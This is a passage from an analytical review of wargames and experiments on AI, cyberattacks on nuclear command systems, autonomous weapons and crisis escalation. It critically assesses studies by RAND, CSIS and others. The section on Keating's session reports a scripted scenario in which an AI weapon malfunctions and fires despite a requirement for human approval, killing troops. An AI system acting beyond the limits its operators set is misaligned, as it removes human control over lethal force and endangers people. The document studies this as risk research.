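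The game tested this view under demanding conditions. Other State had invaded, its nuclear forces were moving, and players knew it was considering a first strike and could disable their missiles. None of the 23 vulnerability-only teams used nuclear weapons, and no team that did use them attributed the decision to fear of a cyber attack. In the surveys, 60% of players in vulnerability-only teams said after the milder scenario that their vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the graver one.

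Neither result settles whether the vulnerability affects nuclear use. The control group did not use nuclear weapons either, so the comparison cannot show that the vulnerability reduced their use, and the claim that it caused restraint rests on players' own accounts. Zero out of 23 is also consistent with a true rate as high as about 12%, which would be high for nuclear war.

Some players refrained from using nuclear weapons because they suspected the weapons would not work. One "thought NC3 might be compromised", and another said "we didn't think we'd be able to" launch. A rival who learned of these doubts would have less to fear from attacking.

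The game also left out the two situations that worry the pessimists most. Both states were equally strong, so no team played a weaker state like North Korea. The vulnerable teams knew only that Other State could attack their NC3, but a 2021 Carnegie Endowment paper predicts pressure to use nuclear weapons once such an attack is under way. An experiment could test this by telling some teams, halfway through, that their command system had started to fail.

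### Does the shape of the network decide the danger?

In the 2026 article, Schneider argues that both sides of the debate have overlooked how states build their nuclear networks. These networks consist of nodes, such as satellites, data centres and command posts, and the links between them. A network with many small nodes and many routes between them, like the internet, keeps working after losing many nodes. If a few large hubs carry most of the traffic, the network can fail after losing one or two of them.

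An attacker can be more confident about the effect of hitting a network with few hubs, which makes a deliberate first strike attractive. More nodes and links reduce that confidence, but they also make it harder for the network's own operators to know what is going on. The outcome also depends on entanglement, the sharing of satellites or communications between nuclear and conventional forces. A state that attacks a shared satellite to win a conventional battle may convince its enemy that a nuclear strike is coming. Schneider combines network structure and entanglement as follows.

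| | Few large hubs, few links | Many small nodes, many links |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional networks share parts | Inadvertent nuclear use most likely | Accidental nuclear use most likely |
| Separate networks | Deliberate nuclear use most likely | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Real arsenals mix these types. For much of the nuclear age, warning of a missile launch depended on a few satellites that did little else. They were easy to cripple, but attacking them would clearly have looked like the start of a nuclear war. Modern states collect warning data from many sensors, so losing one matters less. But they send the data to a few processing centres that also serve conventional forces, which makes those centres tempting targets. Governments deliberately keep command posts few, because preventing an unauthorised launch requires limiting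 who can order one.

The argument fits the wargame well. Players read on a card that their exploit would cut off the rival's ability to launch, which in effect described a network with a single point of failure. The argument also explains predelegation, since teams that gave more commanders the authority to launch were adding nodes to the command network and giving up control in exchange for resilience. But the game did not vary the structure of either state's network, and the article derives its predictions from theory. A direct test could give every team the same exploit and vary only whether the rival's command system had one hub or twenty.

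In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a podcast about the article, Schneider says she began this work convinced that uncertainty would be the main route to war. In her games, uncertainty mostly made players anxious and slow, while cyber capabilities gave them confidence. She now sees more danger in deliberate escalation by states that are sure they have found a weak point. Yet the article concludes that attacks on data are the most dangerous, because they are more feasible than destroying a command post and can lead to accidental nuclear use. These judgements can both be right, since an attack that is less tempting to plan may be easier to carry out, but they call for different defences.

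Her example of an attack on data comes from her time as a young Air Force officer in South Korea, watching a screen for signs of a North Korean invasion. When a suspicious track appeared, a more experienced colleague knew which sensor tended to malfunction at that hour, so she could distrust that sensor and still believe the rest. Now that software merges data from many sensors, she thinks she would have to believe everything on the screen or nothing. A hacker who altered a little of the data could leave an officer with either a false alarm or no usable warning.

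Given these trade-offs, Schneider recommends that states spread out their sensors and data processing. Where they cannot spread out authority, they should heavily protect the few command posts and give them several independent ways to send orders. Operators should learn where their systems are weak so that they do not mistake a fault for an attack. These measures cost money, and the added complexity carries a risk of accidents, as her table shows.

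An agreement not to attack one another's NC3 would be cheaper, but Schneider and colleagues doubt that states would keep to one, since neither side could check whether the other had an exploit in reserve. The players' behaviour supports that doubt. By the more serious scenario, about five in six teams with only an exploit had used it, and teams whose rival also had one were not deterred by knowing this.

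## Does machine-speed decision-making cause escalation that players did not intend?

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame on this question that ended in a lethal exchange neither side had predicted. Its researchers partly blamed the speed of autonomous systems, but the sequence of moves better supports two other causes. One side could not understand what the other side's AI was doing, and attacks on uncrewed craft seemed low-risk until the response to them killed people. In the nuclear command game, some teams had wanted retaliation to go ahead without a leader's order. The machines in RAND's game, by contrast, took part in ordinary naval operations, and the opposing side could respond to what they did.

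### How the RAND game unfolded

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame set in a future where China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all of them have autonomous systems. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether conflicts can escalate at machine speed when decisions happen at machine speed.

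The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves later that year. Much of the action takes place at the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

| Move | Part played by machines | Response |
|---|---|---|
| China declares that it will impose its will on the region, and the United States launches a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier | The attack cuts the carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for advising commanders | Little effect, because the carrier was not very modern |
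| Japan and the United States hold a large exercise around the Senkakus | They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy | China watches |
| China blockades a single Japanese port with a single destroyer | China's AI directs the ship there | The Americans see no point in the move, and the blockade fails |
| China starts unrestricted submarine operations and tries to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | AI and ship-launched drones help, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship is sunk | Japan and the United States send anti-submarine forces |
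| China shoots down their anti-submarine aircraft | The aircraft are autonomous, with nobody on board | Japan and the United States sink a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths |
| China fires missiles at the Japanese and American fleets | Missile defences engage the attack | The fleets suffer casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory |

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next. Wong recalls that the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but she says the game changed after the first human deaths.

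### Was speed the cause?

RAND lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's findings. Wong's own summary is slightly different. It describes machines escalating in ways that people did not expect and could not manage, which could happen even if the machines acted slowly.

None of the moves in the Sasakawa account depends on a machine firing before a person could stop it. The autonomous missile defences had no targets during the exercise, because China only watched. A blockade of one port develops over hours or days, so people have time to overrule the software that proposed it. Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, and China launched its missile attack in retaliation. The foundation attributes the escalation to the machines' obscure reasoning and to people finding it easier to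 attack something with no crew.

The second of these causes fits the drone experiments, in which teams tolerated the loss of a single drone. In RAND's game, during a blockade, one ally lost an uncrewed cargo ship and then both allies lost uncrewed aircraft. They retaliated against a target with people in it. If China's players had expected their attacks on uncrewed craft to have few consequences for them, this was inadvertent escalation that did not require machine-speed decisions.

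A real exchange followed a similar path in February 2018. The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, recounts that an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, and Israel shot it down. Israel then bombed the airbase it had flown from, and Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid. In response, Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. People made the decisions to retaliate, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened.

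Wargames with human players are also poorly suited to measuring the effects of speed. Players need time to discuss a missile exchange that would last forty seconds, so a rule, an umpire or a player must decide what the machine would have done. Designers who expect speed to cause escalation can easily write rules that produce that result.

RAND calls its study exploratory. A single game of this kind can show that a route to war is conceivable and bring up steps that its designers had not imagined, which Wong considers the main value of gaming, but it cannot show how likely that route is. No control group faced the same crisis with slower machines, and the Chinese team, which opened by declaring that it would impose its will, might have escalated with any equipment.

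Later games have come close to this question without testing it. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) studied how well remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles performed in small land battles. Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) explored whether long-range underwater drones could help the United States deter or counter Chinese action against Taiwan. The CSIS games of 2023 assigned players at random, but varied what players knew about a rival's AI rather than how fast it acted. A direct test would put teams in the same crisis with the same weapons, and give some teams ten minutes to cancel a machine's response and others ten seconds.

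### Who decides and who is on board

RAND's researchers also compared the two sides by whether people or machines made the decisions and which of them were on the battlefield. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, they concluded that escalation is less likely when people decide and machines fight, because people can pause and losing a machine is less serious than losing people. They judged the reverse, where machines decide and people are exposed, to be the most dangerous combination. Japan and the United States mostly fought the first way, while China mostly fought the second way because it relied on AI for many decisions but still had many crewed ships.

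The game is weak support for the comparison, although the comparison is sensible in theory. The two sides also had different aims and different players, and the side with people in charge was the first to kill anyone. Japan and the United States had few people at risk, but their opponent's submarine had a crew. A government therefore cannot keep a conflict bloodless just by sending only machines, because the other side may send people.

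Restraint also had a drawback for Japan and the United States. By keeping people in charge, they let China decide when the conflict would intensify, and they spent much of the game reacting. A commander who drew a lesson from this game might well choose faster and less restrained machines.

It is also uncertain whether China would behave as it did in the game. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders want AI to strengthen Beijing's control over operations, so they are unlikely to let machines decide. Sacks thinks the Communist Party's desire for central control discourages handing decisions to machines, but its distrust of its own officers' judgement makes doing so more appealing.

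### Crews as tripwires

RAND's finding that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones rests on the old idea of a tripwire force. Such a force is too small to stop an invasion, but an invader cannot avoid killing some of its members, which makes it very hard for their government to stay out of the war. Sacks cites the strategist Glenn Snyder, who compared these troops to a plate-glass window that an attacker has to break. The Army brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961 could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but it ensured that a Soviet attack would kill Americans.

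An uncrewed ship in the same position gives an attacker less to fear. Lin-Greenberg found a mild reaction to the loss of a drone. This makes a shootdown less dangerous, but it also makes the drone a weaker deterrent, because a rival who expects mild retaliation has more reason to shoot. Some teams in the 2015 CNAS game seem to have understood this, since they avoided drones when they wanted to look determined.

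RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment, which seems to contradict the tripwire logic. A distinction that Sacks takes from the political scientist James Fearon may explain how both findings could be true. A government can show resolve by sinking costs, which means paying for something in advance, such as a deployment abroad. It can also tie its hands, so that its leaders would suffer politically if they did not respond to an attack. An expensive uncrewed fleet sinks costs just as a crewed one does, which may reassure an ally. But it ties the government's hands less, because destroying it kills nobody. An ally could therefore see as firm a commitment as before, while an enemy saw a fleet that was less risky to attack.

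### Autonomy settings as signals

Players in RAND's game also signaled resolve by moving their systems between more and less autonomous settings. Setting a ship to fire automatically when a rival crosses a line commits the player in advance, so the rival cannot hope that the ship's captain will lose nerve.

The best example of using autonomy to deter an opponent, the fully autonomous missile defences in the Senkaku exercise, is inconclusive. The setting may have deterred China, or China may never have meant to interfere. Missile defences also threaten only incoming missiles, so China had little to fear from the setting unless it planned to attack. Even on an offensive weapon, an autonomous setting is an awkward signal, because nobody outside the ship can see it and the crew can change it back in seconds.

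Sacks examines the problem using a hypothetical naval blockade in which autonomous vessels attack any foreign craft that comes too close. The blockade's stability depends on how reliably the vessels behave and on whether the rival knows how they will behave.

| | The rival understands the signal | The rival does not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| The vessels behave predictably | Tripwire deterrence: both sides know where the line is and what happens if someone crosses it | Single-side uncertainty: the rival may advance because it doubts the vessels will work |
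| The vessels behave unpredictably | Tripwire bluff: the threat works until the rival discovers the weakness | Brinkmanship: neither side knows what will happen |

Tripwire deterrence is the most stable of the four, so Sacks recommends testing autonomous weapons openly. That would require armed forces to show their rivals data that could help defeat the weapons, which they are usually reluctant to do. Test results may also not hold in combat, where conditions often differ from those in the tests.

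Unlike the brigade in Berlin, a machine tripwire would not leave both governments time to think after the first shots. The autonomous blockade starts shooting as soon as a ship crosses the line, even if the ship's engines have failed and the current has carried it there. People could die without either government having intended a confrontation, which would be accidental escalation.

### The flash-war argument

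The idea of a flash war borrows from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. The idea assumes that armed forces let machines respond automatically, that the machines of rival states set each other off, that events move too fast for people to correct them, and that each side mistakes the result for a deliberate attack.

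Armed forces already let machines respond to attacks automatically. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes armoured vehicles that shoot down incoming rocket-propelled grenades before the crew knows about them. American warships with the Aegis combat system have a mode called Auto-Special, which automatically shoots down incoming missiles according to preset rules. These systems perform narrow, defensive tasks, so they do not show that governments will automate attacks.

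The second premise depends on the rules each side writes. Suppose a destroyer's software shoots at any drone within 20 kilometres, and a rival's coastal battery automatically fires at any ship that has shot at one of its drones. If a drone drifts off course, the destroyer shoots it down, and within a few minutes the battery is firing missiles at the destroyer. If an officer has to approve the battery's launch, the exchange can end with the loss of one drone. If both sides automate only the interception of incoming missiles, the exchange cannot begin, because neither machine fires first.

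The argument that machine speed causes unintended escalation requires at least one side to automate the use of force against something other than an incoming weapon. The risk is greater when neither side knows what rules the other's systems follow. AI Frontiers expects opposing military AI systems to meet for the first time in a real confrontation, since no state will reveal its best systems beforehand. *Disrupting Deterrence* (Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, 2022) examined eight emerging technologies and concluded that interacting forms of automation carry very significant risks for stability. It also found that a single technology usually enables deterrence failure and is not the main cause. That fits RAND's game, in which the crisis was already severe when the first machine acted.

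The third premise, that people will have too little time, is most convincing for cyber operations. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that logistics slow down physical war but not cyberwar. Ships have to sail and launchers have to reload. A physical flash war would therefore probably have pauses in which leaders could stop it, though people would already have died. A software exchange might have no such pause, but players in most of the cyber games did not retaliate for network attacks. The danger would be much greater if the exchange reached nuclear command systems or killed civilians.

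Time to cancel an attack helps only if the officer is alert enough to use it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. But The Forge notes that people supervise automated systems badly, because they trust the machine and stop paying attention. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines flight were so busy with a faulty indicator light that they did not notice the autopilot had begun a slow descent. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, and 101 people died.

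AI Frontiers argues that machine speed matters mainly because of the weapons it makes possible. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. Hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could reduce this to less than ten minutes. People would still make the decision, but in a hurry, and they might settle on the first idea proposed. Limiting the weapons themselves could reduce this danger, but banning automatic decisions would not.

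Militaries can also slow their own machines by restricting automatic fire to defence, or by requiring approval before a system attacks a ship or a base. Scharre proposes "circuit breakers", a term also taken from finance, where stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too fast. But no authority can stop two hostile navies at once, as an exchange can stop all its buyers and sellers. A state that slows only its own machines may lose the first battle, as Japan and the United States lost the initiative in RAND's game. Slow rules can still be useful, but they are easiest to accept where being a few seconds late does little harm, for example on patrols far from the coast.

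The RAND game best supports the last premise, that each side will misread the other. The American players could not work out why one destroyer was blockading one port, and RAND concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. Accidents can also be misread. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Forge blames the ship's automated Aegis system for identifying the airliner as a fighter, although the US Navy's investigation found that the equipment had worked and the crew had misread it. Iranian leaders called the shootdown deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go and fight America. Yet later that month Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq, so a government that believes an attack was deliberate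 may still decide not to escalate.

Faster machines could also calm a crisis by reducing uncertainty, a possibility CSIS raised. A machine that sorts radar contacts in ten seconds instead of five minutes gives a commander almost five more minutes to think, but the commander may use them to shoot sooner, especially if the rival has a similar machine. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's argument that AI may instead increase uncertainty by helping armed forces deceive each other. He thinks this could preserve nuclear deterrence, because nobody could be confident of finding and destroying all of a rival's weapons. Information may therefore calm a crisis when it corrects a false alarm, and make one worse when it reveals a target.

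*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* tentatively concludes that more automation with less human decision-making will increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, but describes the discussion as largely theoretical and speculative.

Some measures against misreading do not depend on settling the debate. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who convened a CNAS wargame on uncrewed systems, told Breaking Defense (2024) that existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air fit these systems badly. Some require precautions that uncrewed vessels cannot take, such as keeping a lookout, and others cover only craft with people on board. He has worked out options for new rules. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which governments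 would share information about their AI-enabled systems. After a collision or a stray shot, one government could then ask the other whether its machine had malfunctioned. The answer would help only if it arrived before any retaliation, so such an agreement works best alongside rules that slow down automatic responses.

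## Do human players act differently when AI is part of the crisis?

Whether players acted differently depended on what the AI was doing. In the CSIS games of 2023, players made much the same choices whether or not they knew how good a rival's AI was, until the fighting became severe. In a Hoover Institution game about Taiwan, teams gave an AI weapon no more freedom to fire when it was more accurate. But professionals in other studies grew hesitant when AI analysed the intelligence or made the decisions. They were also less forgiving of a deadly accident when the rival's weapon used AI.

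### Knowing how good a rival's AI is

CSIS put 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, in charge of Green State. Green State had a treaty with Orange State, a small country in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could still retaliate after a first strike.

CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same packet except for the intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI. The informed group learned what that AI could do and that it was roughly as capable as their own. The uninformed group knew that Purple State had AI, but not how capable it was or how its leaders used it.

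CSIS scripted Purple State's moves, which grew more violent over three rounds. The game opened with the maritime dispute, and each player picked three responses from the menu of 24. In the second round, Purple State fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing as many as 20 Orange State personnel and four Green State advisers. In the third, it struck both countries, hitting Green State's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

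After each attack, players chose a military response and which part of Purple State's "battle network" to hit: its sensors, communication links, data processing, decision-making or weapons. They also rated how far their choice might push the conflict towards nuclear war, from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians).

| What CSIS compared | Informed players | Uninformed players | Significant difference? |
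|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: type of response | Mostly a mix of diplomacy, information, force and economic pressure | The same | No |
| Round 1: severity of response, from 1 to 6 | 10 choices at level 1, 14 at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1, 23 at level 3 | No |
| Rounds 2 and 3: target | Decision-making and data processing | Weapons | No |
| Round 2: expected reaction | Limited conventional strikes | The same | No |
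| Round 3: expected reaction | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | The same | No |
| Round 3: military response | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, still conventional | Yes |

The players' discussions help explain the first-round signals. Informed players expected a rival with good AI to notice even a faint signal, so they could begin with quiet diplomacy and extra intelligence-gathering. Uninformed players made more mid-level moves to test what Purple State could do and how determined it was. They also put more effort into diplomacy to reach the people behind the algorithms.

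The counts are weak evidence of a difference. If every choice had been independent, chance would produce a gap like the one at level 3 about one time in 20. But the choices weren't independent, because each player made three after talking with the rest of the room, and a gap could have appeared at any of six levels. The percentages CSIS gives also imply just under 80 choices, although 29 players picking three each should have made 87. And if the average severity was about the same in both groups, as CSIS reports, the informed players must have balanced their milder signals with some harsher ones.

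Both groups wanted more reconnaissance near Purple State, and both worried that Purple State's AI might misinterpret it. Informed players thought an algorithm would weigh probabilities and not simply conclude that war was coming. CSIS adds that historical training data would include a great deal of reconnaissance and very few wars. This reassurance depends on which data the system is given. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and its bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

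Once the missiles had landed, informed players wanted to disrupt Purple State's decision-making, for example by confusing the AI that advised its leaders, in the hope of slowing the crisis and giving people time to respond. They were warier of attacking data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications, because civilian deaths could provoke a harsher reply. Uninformed players preferred to destroy weapons, which would weaken Purple State however good its AI was. Some of them feared that cutting its communications would leave its algorithms giving advice based on old information.

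The groups differed most in the third round, when everyone agreed that the two states were at war. Informed players still chose limited strikes, and said they were signalling to Purple State's leaders and its algorithms that a way out remained. Uninformed players chose stronger strikes to make up for what they did not know, hoping to "escalate to de-escalate", or hit hard enough to make the rival stop. CSIS suggests this could be a new form of inadvertent escalation, in which a government attacks partly to find out what its rival can do.

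In the nuclear command game, by contrast, some players held back because they doubted their own weapons. The two results are compatible, since doubting your own weapons is a reason to wait, while doubting a rival's may be a reason to strike first and hard. But the CSIS result is the only statistically significant one among six comparisons. If knowing about the rival's AI made no difference, six independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

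The data don't support CSIS's conclusions that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and that officials should stop worrying about Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. CSIS puts more weight on the five comparisons that found no significant difference, but such a result means only that chance could easily have produced the gap. The true gap could still be large. With about 15 players in each group, a test would miss a difference as large as 30% versus 60% more than half the time. Players in the two rooms also gave different reasons for their choice of targets, which hints at a real difference that the tests missed.

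No group faced a rival without AI. CSIS acknowledges the small sample and proposes adding versions in which the rival has no AI, or better AI than the players. Without those versions, the games provide evidence about the effect of not knowing about a rival's AI, but very little about the effect of AI itself.

### Letting an AI weapon fire

Schneider, who led the nuclear command experiment, helped design a game in which the players' own side had AI. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or universities played it in 48 teams. Each team acted as deputies to the American cabinet and advised the president.

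In the scenario, set in 2026, the United States promises Taiwan new missiles, China rehearses an invasion, and an American aircraft carrier group sails towards the Taiwan Strait. Boats from China's maritime militia, civilian vessels that work with its armed forces, crowd the American ships. One boat fires on a helicopter that is bringing security staff to a destroyer with a mechanical fault. Nobody is hurt, but the American crews are overworked and their defences are too slow for the number of threats.

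The commander asks permission to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of all the ships, tells friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first. The system can wait for a person to approve each shot, but it is 25 to 30% more effective when it fires on its own. The president wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Each team recommended rules for opening fire and for using the system.

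The researchers randomly varied whether the system had judged threats correctly 70–85% or 95–99% of the time in tests, and whether its crews had basic or extensive training.

In the second move, the president has switched the system on regardless of the team's advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer using it opens fire on militia boats and kills Chinese fishermen. In one version, China claims control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and intelligence reports describe a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe to take the island. In the other, China condemns the shooting and announces exercises, but calls for calm.

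Neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a significant effect on what the human teams recommended. China's behaviour did affect their second plan, which is not surprising, since China either seized control around Taiwan or called for calm. Because these factors were relevant to different decisions, the game does not show that players cared more about China than about the system.

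Accuracy may have made so little difference because even the more accurate system would make some mistakes. If it assessed 200 boats and aircraft, it would misjudge two to ten of them at 95–99% accuracy and 30 to 60 at 70–85%. A team that wanted to avoid any mistaken killing would keep a person in charge in both cases. With only about 24 teams reading each version, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

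Teams chose an aggressive option in the second move 94% of the time if their first had been aggressive, compared with 65% if it had been de-escalatory. But Lamparth and colleagues counted almost everything except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive in the second move, including gathering foreign intelligence. They call this classification subjective, and it makes the percentages a poor guide to how many teams wanted to fight.

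In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Joshua Keating (2026) describes a session in autumn 2025 in which American political staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese commanders. Their AI system had been right 95% of the time in tests. Keating's group switched it on but required a person's approval before it fired. Every other group also required approval, and continued to do so however dangerous the crisis became.

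In the script, the system malfunctioned and fired even when players had required human approval, killing American troops and bringing the two countries close to war. The session could therefore show how players responded to an accident, but not whether requiring approval would have prevented one. A malfunction that bypasses the human operator is possible, but it is a different danger from a person approving a bad recommendation, and players had no way to guard against it.

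Players can refuse to let an AI weapon fire and still choose a confrontational policy towards the rival themselves. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) reports that in a customised Stanford game, hosted by George Mason University in December 2023, the human team kept trying to shape and coerce China's behaviour, at times aggressively. This evidence comes from one team in one game.

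### When a rival's machine kills or threatens

In the Hoover game, the players had to deal with an accident their own side had caused. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, instead gave American national security experts a scenario in which a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts thought the accident deserved retaliation more when the weapon used AI than when only people had operated it.

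Together with the drone experiments, this result suggests that people respond differently depending on whether a machine was destroyed or did the killing. Players were milder when the rival had destroyed a machine, while experts were harsher when a machine had killed people. The survey suggests that victims may forgive a sailor's mistake sooner than a computer's, possibly because they blame the leaders who gave a machine the power to kill. That could weaken part of the case for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which is that a government whose AI weapon misfires might calm the other side by explaining that it malfunctioned.

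Players can also make automation part of a deliberate threat. Some teams in the nuclear command game planned to announce that retaliation would go ahead even if their leaders could not order it. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

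Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people react when they face an automated nuclear threat, such as a ship set to fire automatically. They expected it to be more believable than a threat that a person must carry out, because a person could lose their nerve. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such commitments to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. British respondents first read a vague warning. They then read that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack, with either Putin or an AI system making the decision. Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions, in random order. The table shows how the AI version changed the answers compared with the Putin version.

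| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO ignored the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39% and 39%) |
| Willingness to ignore the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28% and 26%) |

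The 2023 version emphasised that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in 2024 because a real system might let a person override the computer. The public still thought the automated threat was more likely to lead to nuclear use, but automation no longer significantly reduced their willingness to defy the threat.

The MPs thought the computer no more likely than Putin to carry out the threat, yet fewer of them would defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved and wanted to avoid the worst case, or that an unprecedented system gave them a better excuse to back down. Both explanations are plausible, but a difference of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is only about ten people. Researchers should replicate the result before any government treats it as a reason to automate,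 or to fear that others will.

The scenario also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Real governments would find this as hard to verify as a ship's autonomy setting. If the public is right about accidents, a threat that keeps NATO out of one war could also make accidental nuclear use more likely.

### Taking advice from AI

In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's other experiment, experts were less likely to take military action when AI on their own side had analysed the intelligence than when people had. That reluctance could stop a government from acting on a false alarm, but it could also lead it to ignore a correct warning.

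Christopher Whyte, of Virginia Commonwealth University, has run two large simulations with military and policy professionals. According to the university's Wilder School, players faced a crisis with no AI, with AI that aided their decisions, or with AI that could make decisions itself. When AI was in charge, players hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it was a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in crises without AI.

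Whyte's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025) describes a similar pattern in homeland security. According to the VCU Wilder School, almost 700 participants from four countries had to respond to interference by a foreign government. They grew wary and unassertive when they saw AI shaping events, but not when it was absent or gave limited help to human analysts. The strength of the reaction depended on their training.

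Whyte's finding about limited help seems to conflict with Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's, whose experts became more cautious even when AI only analysed intelligence. The difference may be whether AI assists a human analyst or replaces one. Officials may be comfortable with software that sorts reports for a colleague they trust, but uneasy when no colleague vouches for the conclusion.

Players who hesitate can still raise tensions. Whyte's players, like the CSIS players, wanted more intelligence, and collecting it during a crisis often means sending ships and aircraft closer to a nervous rival.

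Critics of military AI mostly worry about the opposite problem, automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, cites Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that the human check sometimes took just 20 seconds and confirmed only that the target was male. Their account, which remains largely unverified, contrasts with the caution in the experiments. The experts there were considering a single, grave decision about an unfamiliar system, whereas an officer who works through a long list with the same system every day has more reason to stop checking.

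Nobody has yet shown how much a trusted AI adviser would change a cabinet's decisions during a crisis. Carnegie Endowment (2024) used an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan to consider how such an adviser might affect groupthink and the speed of decisions, but did not run an experiment. Rautenbach recommends wargames that compare teams with and without AI support over several rounds. These games would suit the problem better than a single survey question, because players could learn to trust the adviser, or stop trusting it after a mistake.

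### Comparing AI with people, and AI with AI

The studies differ in whose AI they concern, what it does and what they compare it with.

| Study | The AI's role | Compared with | Did people act differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Supports the rival's decisions and forces | The same rival, with its AI unknown | Only in the last round |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Aims and fires the players' own weapons | Less accurate AI, or a less trained crew | No |
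| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, intelligence | Analyses intelligence for the experts' side | Human analysts | Yes, less willing to use force |
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, accident | Part of a rival's weapon that kills by accident | Human operators | Yes, more willing to retaliate |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Launches the rival's nuclear weapons | A human leader | Yes, on some measures |
| Whyte | Makes decisions in a crisis | No AI, or AI as an aid | Yes, more hesitant |

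The studies that compared AI with people, or with no AI, found differences. The two wargames that compared one AI with another, or a known AI with an unknown one, mostly did not. The presence of AI may matter more to people than how good it is. But the two wargames also had the fewest independent observations, and small effects are easier to detect in surveys. A version of the Hoover game in which human gunners fired on the militia boats would help distinguish between these explanations.

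Results for AI in one role also can't be assumed to hold for another. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were reluctant to act on AI's analysis and quick to punish an AI accident. Suspicion of machines could explain both reactions, even though the first led to less force and the second to more. Similarly, we can't infer from the Hoover teams' caution about their own weapon how they would have treated China if a Chinese machine had fired first.

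Some of these reactions may fade. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg published their surveys in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain experience with it. Whyte, however, concludes that exposure alone will not remove the hesitation, because people remain unsure what the system can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. Later evidence is mixed. Keating notes that the top American general in South Korea has told reporters he regularly consults ChatGPT on command decisions, but players in the 2025 session still insisted that a person approve every shot.

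## Do AI models escalate more than human players in the same kind of game?

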